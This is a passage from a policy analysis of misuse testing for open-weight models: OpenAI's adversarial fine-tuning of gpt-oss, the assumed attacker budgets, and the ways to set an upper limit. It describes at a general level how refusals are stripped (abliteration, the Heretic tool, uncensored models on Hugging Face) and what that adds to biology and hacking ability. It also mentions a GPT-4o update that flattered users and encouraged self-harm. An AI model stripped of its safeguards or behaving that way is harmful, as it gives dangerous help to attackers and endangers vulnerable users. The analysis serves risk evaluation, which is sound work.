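Training substantially improved the model's scores on many of the biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. Removing refusals is cheap, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. An attacker with a few hundred dollars could therefore probably get much of the same improvement, but not all of it, because OpenAI also trained the model to browse better.

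The study also reports scores for a version with only its refusals removed. With the released model and the fully trained one, that makes three points on the curve of capability against budget. Without a cost for each version, readers can't tell how much an attacker would have to spend to raise the score.

### Training for hacking

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high school, college or unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with security tools already installed. It could browse the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions. They used a separate public set of challenges to decide when to stop training and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

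The score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI puts the trained model 3 percentage points below o3. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original model had never refused a task in the hacking tests. Browsing hardly helped either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent.

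The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from an internal precursor to o3, and had gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The team projected that by retrying alone, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 percent on the professional set.

The five cyber ranges were harder. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Every model scored 0 percent on them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints. This may be because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card gives results for the released one.

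Every model scored 0 percent, so none of them could complete these attacks unaided. But a model that failed at the last step would get the same score as one that failed at the first, so training could have brought gpt-oss much closer to success without changing this result.

Wallace and colleagues blame most of the failures on weaknesses that have little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that 264 more challenges made little difference. The training may also have made little difference because the challenges were too few or too narrow. They covered cryptography well but included no zero-days, which are real software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Training on two or three larger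 sets of challenges would have helped show which explanation was right.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after fine-tuning. In the August 2025 paper, Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract of the ICLR version, they no longer mention the decision and write instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

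This conclusion is partly about marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and therefore overestimated what gpt-oss would add. This strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk.

The argument gets weaker if every developer uses it. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 4 points higher than DeepSeek R1. If ten developers in turn each released a model that beat the best open-weight model so far by 4 points, each could call its own contribution small, but together they would have raised the best open-weight score by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

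### Whether the test cost seven figures

The paper doesn't state what OpenAI spent. The seven-figure sum describes the attacker, though a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of the test. Before publication, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One of the 11 was to clarify the assumptions about attackers with few resources, but OpenAI left cost estimates for later in its response.

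A rough estimate puts the cost of the hacking training at $1,150. Suppose the model went through the 264 challenges ten times, made 16 attempts at each challenge each time, and used 100,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 4.2 billion tokens. The model uses 5.1 billion of its parameters on each token, so at the chip speeds in the earlier reinforcement-learning example, training on the tokens takes about 90 GPU hours and generating them takes about 300.

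At those speeds, the model would have to attempt every challenge about 139,000 times to spend $1 million. The real cost per attempt was probably higher, since chips tend to run models of this design less efficiently and sit idle while commands run. But even if the chips worked at a tenth of the assumed speed and OpenAI made 36 runs to find good settings, the total would be about $415,000. OpenAI may have trained for much longer than this, and the paper doesn't give enough information for a similar estimate of the biology training. Still, the hacking test could easily have cost far less than the attacker's assumed budget.

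A shortage of challenges seems to have limited the training more than the price of chips did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data were "relatively small-scale". At the earlier figure of $800 per challenge, $1 million would pay for 1,250 new ones, nearly five times as many as OpenAI used. The paper sets no budget for this labour, though spending on new challenges would probably have helped the attacker more than spending on more GPU hours.

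In other ways, OpenAI was better equipped than almost any attacker. Few outsiders have equally good training software, access to OpenAI's internal biology datasets, or an unreleased model to produce sample solutions. So the test is good evidence of what excellent methods can do with a modest amount of data, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by spending several million dollars on fine-tuning.

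### What the test left out

The largest omission was further pre-training, in which an attacker continues the model's original training on large amounts of new text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of the original training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues accept that training the model on the filtered documents might improve it more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge. The assumed attacker could afford to try this, since $1 million would rent about 16 percent of the GPU hours used in the original training run.

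Wallace and colleagues do suggest that attackers may get no quick gains from more biology text, because gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini did about equally well on biology once neither refused. The two models had similar general abilities, but o4-mini hadn't had its biology data halved. However, a model that has seen half of a dataset may have learned most of what it contains, which isn't true of documents that OpenAI removed entirely. The comparison with o4-mini is therefore little evidence about the removed documents, which would interest an attacker most.

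The team also used fairly simple tools. OpenAI did not try having several copies of the model divide up a task, which has improved results for other researchers. Reviewers recommended that OpenAI generate several candidate answers in every test and pick the best one, but OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain. The reviewers persuaded OpenAI to add training data on debugging protocols, so the first version of the test had used an even smaller training set.

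All of these omissions would tend to make the fine-tuned model look less capable than an attacker could make it. Correcting them might not have brought gpt-oss to High, and in biology it was still well short of experts at debugging protocols. But the omissions make it hard to treat the result as the worst case for an attacker with millions of dollars.

### An expert attacker and a threshold about novices

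A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. A novice could not have run this test and probably could not have assembled all of its biology data, so Wallace and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

Testing with a developer's full effort works when the result is reassuring. If OpenAI's specialists couldn't train the model to a dangerous level, a novice working alone is very unlikely to manage it. The test would have been less useful if the model had reached High, because it would not have shown whether a novice could achieve that or only a company like OpenAI. A novice might also use a model that an expert had already fine-tuned, in which case the novice's own budget matters much less.

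For hacking, the assumed attacker is closer to the one OpenAI worries about. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. Some of those attackers work for states, and a seven-figure budget may be too low for them, since RAND's top level allows up to $1 billion for one operation.

### Later open-weight models

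The hacking result is also a poor guide to newer models. OpenAI blamed much of gpt-oss's failure on poor time management and tool use, and open-weight models have since improved a lot at long tasks. Amazon reports that Ergo solved 65 percent of a set of software tasks kept out of its training, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.5 and 41 percent for Opus 4.8, both closed models of the previous generation. If those weaknesses kept gpt-oss from learning much from 264 challenges, a model without them might learn more from the same set.

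Government testers have seen the improvement in hacking itself. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

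The published assessment limits each attempt to 100 million tokens but mentions no fine-tuning. At the earlier estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, ten attempts would cost up to $5,000. The assessment therefore describes what an attacker with a few thousand dollars could do with the unmodified model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have added little, but the effect of domain training is unknown.

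That was hard to test in practice because the institutes published their assessment on 23 July 2026, before the planned release of the weights on 27 July. An outside tester can't freely fine-tune a model without its weights, so testing this before release requires the developer to provide them or do the training itself. The test is easier after release, but by then attackers can download the weights too.

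Kimi K3 also had room to improve. On a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so an attacker might close some of the gap by building similar tasks and training the model on them.

The best open-weight models also change quickly, so comparisons of marginal risk can go out of date. CAISI (2026), the American institute, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, with hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from that February. AISI, the British institute, chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its hacking tests because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 about a month after GLM-5.2's release. A developer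 that compares its fine-tuned model with the best open alternative may need to repeat the comparison just before release, as OpenAI did when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through its study.

Developers would have more options if they could remove a dangerous capability once a test had found it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and they called for methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that developers could apply after a worrying test result. The method had to withstand both fine-tuning and direct edits that disable refusals, and it had to leave other useful skills intact. The experiments used harmless stand-ins, such as recalling facts and running code, and no method met all the requirements.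 A developer whose model fails a fine-tuning test may therefore have to withhold the weights or train a new model. Either step would be wasteful if the test assumed an attacker with a much larger budget than any the model will face.

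## When one actor pays and others use the result

Matching assumes that the person who pays for the fine-tuning is the person who misuses the model. Under this rule, a developer worried about a novice with $1,000 would test with about $1,000. But fine-tuning produces a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. If someone else spends $500,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model and publishes the result, the novice can download it.

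The novice's effective budget is then:

effective fine-tuning budget = the larger of the user's own budget and the largest budget of anyone who publishes a suitable model

A budget based on what one publisher spent can be too low, because contributions add up. One group might publish $400,000 worth of expert examples and another might spend $100,000 training a model on them. A novice attacker who uses that model gets $500,000 worth of fine-tuning, although neither group spent that much. The budget can also be too high, because a publisher may have spent most of the money on skills the attacker doesn't need.

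The formula covers only the fine-tuning. The novice still has to run the model and carry out the attack with their own money, skill and time. But running a model takes less skill than fine-tuning one. Zhang's hypothetical graduate researcher, for example, can run a model but is two skill tiers short of being able to fine-tune one.

### Hobbyists who remove refusals

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusals removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The survey also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original, in formats that are easier to run on ordinary computers. Only 24 percent of the people who made originals also published compressed copies, so often one person removes the refusals, another repackages the model and a third uses it.

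Other counts are higher, mainly because they include copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025, but about three-quarters were compressed versions of others. The total also includes some models that never had safeguards.

Much of the recent growth comes from abliteration, which edits a model's parameters directly to suppress refusals and needs no training examples. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command in late 2025. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic's release and 338 per month afterwards.

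In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 modified models. They complied with 80.0 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models.

Removing refusals was already cheap, so sharing adds little to the novice's effective budget in dollars. Sharing matters more because the novice no longer needs any skill in modifying models. A developer should therefore remove refusals before testing an open-weight model, even if the attacker it has in mind couldn't do so. It should do this carefully itself rather than rely on a version found online. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, warns that removing refusals can make a model less capable, and a test of a damaged copy would understate the risk.

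Hobbyists rarely seem to add dangerous skills to models. Lin and colleagues found that makers advertised offensive cybersecurity in the descriptions of only 413 of the 11,598 models studied, or 3.6 percent, though the models' actual hacking ability could be higher or lower than claimed. 10a Labs classified 25 percent of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models as explicitly malicious. The hacking tools and malware generators among them relied on prompts and connected software, not further training. This evidence supports assuming that every attacker has a model that doesn't refuse, but not that every attacker has one with $500,000 of domain training.

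### Companies that train for honest work

A stronger reason to assume expensive domain training is that people who mean no harm may do it. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could pick up dangerous skills as a side effect of training for harmless purposes, such as scientific research or computer security.

A company building a research assistant can hire specialists openly, which an attacker can't. If the company then publishes the model, an attacker benefits from the specialists' work without recruiting them. The company may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker can remove those refusals cheaply.

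The clearest example so far is in security. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on worked solutions to security tasks, including finding an input that triggers a known software flaw, writing a patch and answering security questions. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find inputs that trigger known flaws, the model's success rate rose from 29.6 to 58.1 percent. Two larger open-weight models scored 43.3 and 51.7 percent with the same tools and time limit.

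Yang and colleagues present their model, OpenAegis, as defensive and announce its release along with the method for making it. In a footnote, they say it carries risks and that users should be verified. Verification could limit who gets the first copies, but it wouldn't stop those users from passing them on.

The training used 256 GPUs. If they were H100s at $2.95 an hour, each day of training cost about $18,000. Someone who only wanted to run the model could compress it to about 200 gigabytes and rent three H100s for $8.85 an hour, so $1,000 would pay for more than 100 hours. Many people who could not have paid for the training could afford that.

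CyberGym gives the model a program's code and a description of a flaw in it, and counts a crash as success. Turning a crash into a working break-in is harder, so the score doesn't measure how much OpenAegis would help a criminal. The result still shows that a published recipe can nearly double a model's score on a relevant skill.

In biology and chemistry, there are published assistants but no similar measurement of a dangerous skill. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to design molecules and plan how to make them. It did better than leading general models and human experts on its developers' test. The developers released the model, the test data and the programs that score its answers. Building scored tasks cost $400,000 in the earlier reinforcement-learning example, so an attacker who could reuse these programs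 might save more from them than from the model. But the developers warn that ether0 may struggle with chemistry unlike its training material.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) published *Biomni R0 32B Preview*, a model for biomedical research built on an open-weight Qwen model. Its download page showed 101 downloads in the previous month, far fewer than popular uncensored models get, though an attacker needs only one copy.

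Training on one kind of biology can also improve performance on another. In *PertMind* (2026), reinforcement learning on data about how cells respond to disturbances improved a model at other biological tasks. Even before this training, the model sometimes answered correctly, and the training seems to have made correct answers more frequent. Training for a legitimate purpose might bring out a latent dangerous ability in the same way, although the experiment didn't test for one.

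Companies could spend much more than these academic projects did. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). If a company with similar resources built such an assistant on an open-weight model and published it, a novice's effective budget could reach millions of dollars.

Only part of that money would help the novice, and the company's accounts wouldn't show how much. A developer could find out by fine-tuning its model as an honest biotechnology company would and then testing it for dangerous capabilities. The developer also wouldn't need to collect weapons-related training data.

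### A state that shares nothing

Suppose a state spends $10 million fine-tuning an open-weight model for its weapons programme and keeps the result secret. Only the state gets a more dangerous model, so developers can still match the budget they assume to the actor they are worried about. A developer worried about the state should assume $10 million, while one worried about novices can ignore the state's spending.

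A state that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model might give it to an armed group it supports. That would raise the group's effective budget to $10 million but leave the public's unchanged. So a developer needs to estimate how much each type of attacker could spend and who else would get the result, since the richest attackers may have the strongest reasons not to share it.

### Reasons to expect less sharing

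One objection, which the surveys support for the sites they cover, is that people rarely publish models they have trained for serious harm. But there are exceptions in cybersecurity. For example, Lin and colleagues found that the company WhiteRabbitNeo had published several series of models tailored for hacking. Image models are a worse precedent. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

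If enough groups can afford the training, someone will probably publish the result, even if each group is unlikely to. Suppose 200 groups could pay for the fine-tuning and each has an independent 1 percent chance of publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. If only five groups could pay, it is 5 percent. The possibility of sharing therefore matters less as fine-tuning gets more expensive, unless the few who can pay include honest companies that want to publish.

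Another objection is that publishing a dangerous model exposes the person who made it. This should deter a terrorist group that wants to stay hidden. A criminal gang might also prefer not to help its competitors. But exposure does little to deter hobbyists who see nothing wrong with what they are doing, or companies that want the credit.

Criminals can also sell access without giving away the file. Lin and colleagues found 20 listings on underground forums that promoted applications built on uncensored models, and another 12 in which experienced users explained how to build such applications. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that selling access could also let people use models too large for home hardware, such as one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Someone with enough money could run a version without refusals and let anyone with an account use it.

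Hosting sites can remove files, which probably reduces casual use. 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52 percent of the compressed copies, and that application developers favoured models that were easy to install. Removing a few large accounts could therefore make uncensored models noticeably less convenient to get.

Removing uncensored models from hosting sites would be much less effective against someone determined to find one. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to five other platforms. Heretic's developer told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if sites start removing abliterated models.

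### Stolen weights and hosted fine-tuning

All of this depends on many people having the original model. If a thief steals a model's weights and keeps them secret, hobbyists can't remove its refusals and honest companies can't turn it into a biology assistant. The thief has to pay for the fine-tuning, so the developer can go back to basing its tests on the thief's own budget. Those tests should still count published datasets, scoring programs and training methods as free, since most of these work on more than one model.

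With hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights, so the customer has no file to publish. The customer could still share an account or resell access, so the provider should assume the budget of the richest customer who might do that. But the provider can close the account and delete the model, which would cut off everyone using it. Casper and colleagues describe a related case from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody could have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

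### A date and a horizon

Published weights remain available while fine-tuning gets cheaper, so an assumed budget needs a date and a period for which the test result should hold. If the cost of a given amount of fine-tuning halves every year, a developer would have to test with $2 million at today's prices to cover an attacker who will have $500,000 in two years. Heretic shows that the skill required can fall faster than the price of chips.

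The period doesn't have to be indefinite, because attackers will eventually have better models to start from. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable on cyber tasks to Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once an equally dangerous open-weight model is available, the older one adds little risk. But a developer whose model would be the first to cross a dangerous threshold can't assume that other developers will soon publish an equally dangerous model, since they may withhold theirs.

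## Where an upper limit could come from

A company that publishes a specialised model can raise a novice's effective budget to millions of dollars, and a state can spend even more on its own. Testers have no natural place to stop considering larger budgets, so they need an upper limit on the budget a test must consider and a reason for ignoring anything larger. AI companies and regulators have used or suggested several such reasons, and another comes from nuclear security.

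### The cost of building a comparable model

Someone who can build a comparable model doesn't need the one being tested, so withholding it wouldn't stop them. A test that informs the release decision can therefore ignore anyone who could pay for the original training. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning when they assumed an attacker who couldn't build gpt-oss from scratch. For gpt-oss-120b, the upper limit on the attacker's budget would be about $6.2 million for computing, plus staff and data.

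Building the model is only part of the attacker's work, though, because they would then have to fine-tune it. If S is the cost of building a comparable model and D is the cost of fine-tuning it to a dangerous level, then:

attacker's cost with the released model = D

attacker's cost without it = S + D

The release is decisive for attackers whose budgets lie between these two amounts. If D is $550,000, as in the earlier example, and S is $6.2 million, the range is $550,000 to $6.75 million. If S is $46,000, as for one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the range is only $550,000 to $596,000.

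Strictly, the argument supports a limit of S + D, but testers don't know D until they have found the budget at which the model becomes dangerous. Using S as the limit is a reasonable shortcut because, if making the model dangerous costs more than S, having the model saves the attacker less than half of the total cost.

The limit is least useful for the most expensive models. If a model cost $1 billion to train, testers would have to consider fine-tuning budgets of up to $1 billion, which is as much as RAND's most capable states spend on a single operation. No tester could afford that, and the limit would exclude only a handful of governments and companies.

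It also equates money with skill. An organisation with $10 million could afford gpt-oss-120b's original training but might have nobody who knows how to train a model. It would still benefit from downloading the model, because fine-tuning is much easier. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological programme shows that rich organisations can lack the skills they need. A tester should therefore exclude only attackers who have the money, staff and data to build a model.

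The limit also falls as training gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every year, a limit of $6.2 million falls to $1.55 million after two years. An old test remains at least as cautious, since the testers considered larger budgets than they would need to now. But the case for continuing to withhold a model weakens, because more people can build their own.

### A fixed share of the original training cost

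Another argument for a limit is based on the original developer's responsibility. A little extra training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while a lot creates something new, for which the developer is less responsible. If the boundary between the two depends on how much training the model originally had, the limit should be a percentage of the original training cost.

Anthropic (2023) set the limit as a percentage of training cost in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of danger, each with its own safeguards. A model reached ASL-3, one level above Anthropic's models at the time, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The model qualified if it met either criterion immediately or after additional work costing "less than 1% of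 the total training cost". That work included fine-tuning, prompting and giving the model tools.

Anthropic wanted the definition to capture a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, in case somebody stole the model and fine-tuned it. The company thought an attacker could almost certainly remove the safety training within the 1 percent limit, so safety training was unlikely to affect whether a model qualified as ASL-3.

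For gpt-oss-120b, 1 percent would be about $62,000. That is 200 times the $310 total for 36 runs of the earlier supervised example, and enough for ten runs of the reinforcement-learning example. It would cover only about an eighth of the $500,000 of expert labour. Labour may not count towards the limit at all, because the original definition refers to "cost" but Anthropic later described the rule as using 1 percent of compute.

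The main flaw is that the percentage isn't tied to attackers' budgets. One percent of $100 million is $1 million, and 1 percent of $1 billion is $10 million, but the attacker has no more money in the second case. The rule also gives efficient developers an easier test. If two companies reach the same level of capability, one for $10 million and the other for $100 million, the first would test with $100,000 and the second with $1 million, although the same people could attack either model. The same problem applies to the 1 to 10 percent that the critic of Rosati and colleagues' defence suggested for a state.

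Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the percentage. Researchers instead had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". At a minimum, they had to fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this in its changelog as a move to matching the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methodologies may become outdated as research advances.

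The new wording is about the right thing but is harder to check. An auditor who knew a model's training cost could have worked out whether Anthropic had spent 1 percent of it, whereas "realistic attackers" needs interpretation. The July 2026 version is slightly more precise. In a footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. That money would have to pay for the whole weapons programme, so testers still have to decide how much would go on fine-tuning.

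The European Commission (2025) set a much larger percentage for a different purpose, which was to decide when somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider, such as documenting the changes. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the rough criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is 700,000 GPU hours, or about $2.1 million.

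If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose a systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, this much compute would cost about $6.8 million and $68,000, respectively. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

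The one-third rule assigns legal duties, and it is a poor basis for limiting testing. The European Commission reasons that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That may be a fair reason to make the modifier responsible, but an attacker won't comply with a provider's duties, and assigning legal responsibility doesn't reduce the harm if the attacker uses the model to cause a disaster. For a $1 billion model, the rule would also put the limit at $333 million.

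The European Commission defends using a percentage on the grounds that the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. The earlier formula for training computation makes this easy to check:

share = (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so the rule allows the same amount of fine-tuning data for large and small models that were trained on the same amount of text. But developers usually train larger models on more text. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes 100 times as much computing to train but only ten times as much to fine-tune on a given dataset. A fixed percentage would then allow ten times as much fine-tuning data, and in a specialised field that much good data may not exist.

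A percentage of the original training compute is also a poor measure of domain training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1 percent would be 150 billion tokens. The 5,000 expert examples in the earlier calculation cost $500,000 to write but came to 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original training text. A tester could use the full 1 percent on cheap text without ever trying the expert examples.

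### The cheapest alternative route

An attacker wants a weapon or a successful break-in and doesn't much care which model helps. They might fine-tune another open-weight model, hire experts or trick a hosted model into helping. If making this model dangerous costs more than the cheapest of those options, its release saves the attacker nothing. The test can therefore stop at the cost of the cheapest alternative. This applies the idea of marginal risk to the budget:

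saving from the release = cost of the cheapest alternative − cost of making this model dangerous

A release saves an attacker nothing if the new model would cost more to make dangerous than an existing one. Suppose an attacker could already make another open-weight model dangerous for $300,000. A developer would then test its new model with budgets of up to $300,000. If the model became dangerous at $40,000, releasing it would save that attacker $260,000 and would give a dangerous model to everyone with between $40,000 and $300,000, who couldn't have afforded one before. If the model were still safe at $300,000, it wouldn't matter much whether it became dangerous at $1 million.

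The cost of building a model from scratch is a useful ceiling because most of an attacker's other options are harder to price. A tester who knew the cost of every option wouldn't need a separate limit for building from scratch.

To find out what the alternatives cost, a tester would have to fine-tune the competing models too. Wallace and colleagues write that they didn't have the capacity to do this for every model in their comparison. Skipping this step makes the limit too high, which is the safer error. Estimates of what experts cost are more likely to make the limit too low, because they may leave out the difficulty of recruiting people for a crime. Zhang points out more generally that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

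Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and that problem applies here too. A strict version of the limit avoids it. If a new model costs at least as much to make dangerous as the cheapest alternative, releasing it doesn't lower the cost of the cheapest route.

Treating a small saving as no saving is a problem because small savings compound. If the cheapest route costs $1 million and each new release cuts that by a fifth, the cost falls to about $107,000 after ten releases. Measurement error can have the same effect, even if every developer means to follow the strict rule. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several percentage points wide, so a model could be somewhat more dangerous than its competitors without the test showing it.

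In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against what people could do with resources such as search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its 2026 policy allows it to take competitors into account, because Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused while less careful developers carried on.

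If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the policy requires it to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

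Those conditions make the argument harder to use carelessly, but a board could still approve ten small steps in a row. A fixed reference date would help more. Developers could compare each new model with the cheapest route that existed on, for example, 1 January 2026, and agree on how far that cost may fall in total. This would overstate what any single release adds, because attackers can also use models released since then, so it would make sense to report a comparison with current alternatives too.

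### The most that similar attackers have spent

An upper limit could be based on past spending, which gives some idea of what a type of attacker can raise and is willing to spend. If no group of that type has ever spent more than a certain amount, a test with a larger budget would guard against an attacker who may not exist. Unlike a percentage of the training cost, this limit uses evidence about real attackers.

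A later case may exceed a limit set at the highest past cost. If the past cases and the next one are similar and independent, each is equally likely to be the most expensive, so the chance that the next case costs more than any of the n earlier ones is 1 ÷ (n + 1). Oftedal found cost estimates for 38 terrorist plots, so the next similar plot would have a 1 in 39 chance (2.6 percent) of costing more than any of them. Over the next 38 plots, the chance that at least one would do so is 50 percent.

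For small cells, the most that past plots have spent is still a useful guide, because even a plot that exceeded it would probably be cheap by the standards of AI training. There is much less evidence for groups pursuing unconventional weapons. If only two past cases are relevant, the next group has a 1 in 3 chance of outspending both. These groups are also the attackers most likely to pay for expensive domain training, so a tester who bases a limit on past spending should add a generous margin.

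The totals also don't show what share of its budget an attacker would spend on fine-tuning. Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million sarin programme included no fine-tuning. If a similar group today put 5 percent of that amount into fine-tuning, it would spend about $3.5 million, and at 30 percent it would spend about $21 million.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments assessing threats to nuclear sites to consider credible capabilities even if no attacker has demonstrated them. It also warns that security systems designed only for known threats might not work against future ones. Similarly, an upper limit on fine-tuning based only on the historical record might be too low for future attackers, because hardly any past attackers could have used fine-tuning.

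Attackers' records also leave out the fine-tuning that honest companies pay for and publish, so the limit should be based on the effective budget.

### The point where more training stops helping

Testers can stop increasing the fine-tuning budget once a model's score stops rising, because a larger budget won't change the conclusion. This limit is appealing because it requires no information about attackers, so it would apply equally to a novice and a state.

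OpenAI's hacking test of gpt-oss seems to be an example, because neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning helped much. The supervised training used solutions from another model, and Wallace and colleagues suspected that these might differ too much from gpt-oss's usual output. Having gpt-oss reword the solutions first made no difference. When several methods fail in the same way, the method is less likely to be the problem. But the data could still be the problem, because the solutions came from the same pool of easier challenges used for reinforcement learning.

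Yang and colleagues later nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on a security test, which shows that OpenAI's plateau isn't a general limit on what security training can do. Their model was larger and newer than gpt-oss and they used a different test, so their result doesn't prove that gpt-oss would have improved with better data.

A tester can check for this by training on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If the scores are 39, 41 and 41, more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help. If they are 31, 36 and 41, the score is still rising by five points with each doubling, and the tester has run out of data before reaching a plateau. Even in the first case, a different kind of data might work better, so it is worth trying some before calling the result a plateau.

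The budgets also have to be far enough apart for an improvement to exceed the margin of error. If each doubling of the budget adds two points and the margin of error is three points, going from $1 million to $2 million would look like no improvement, but six doublings, to $64 million, would add 12 points.

A flat stretch can also come before the improvement. If capability rises with spending along an S-shaped curve, like the one in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the curve is flat at both ends, and a tester with a small budget could mistake the flat stretch at the start for the upper limit.

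### A decision by a public authority

Nuclear regulators also have to decide how capable an attacker to plan for. They set a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers that the operator of a nuclear site must be able to defend against. In the process the IAEA recommends, government agencies first collect intelligence and describe credible attackers, including their numbers, skills, tools and funding. They then select the attackers who could cause unacceptable harm, adjust the description for policy reasons and tailor it to particular sites.

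The American system for nuclear security assumes that operators can't be responsible for every possible attack. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule describes the attackers against whom "private security forces should reasonably have to defend". An older rule, the Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing specific protection against an enemy of the country, whether a foreign government or anyone else, which leaves the government to deal with such enemies. When the Commission proposed the 2007 rule, it also considered airport and airline security the best protection against attacks from the air.

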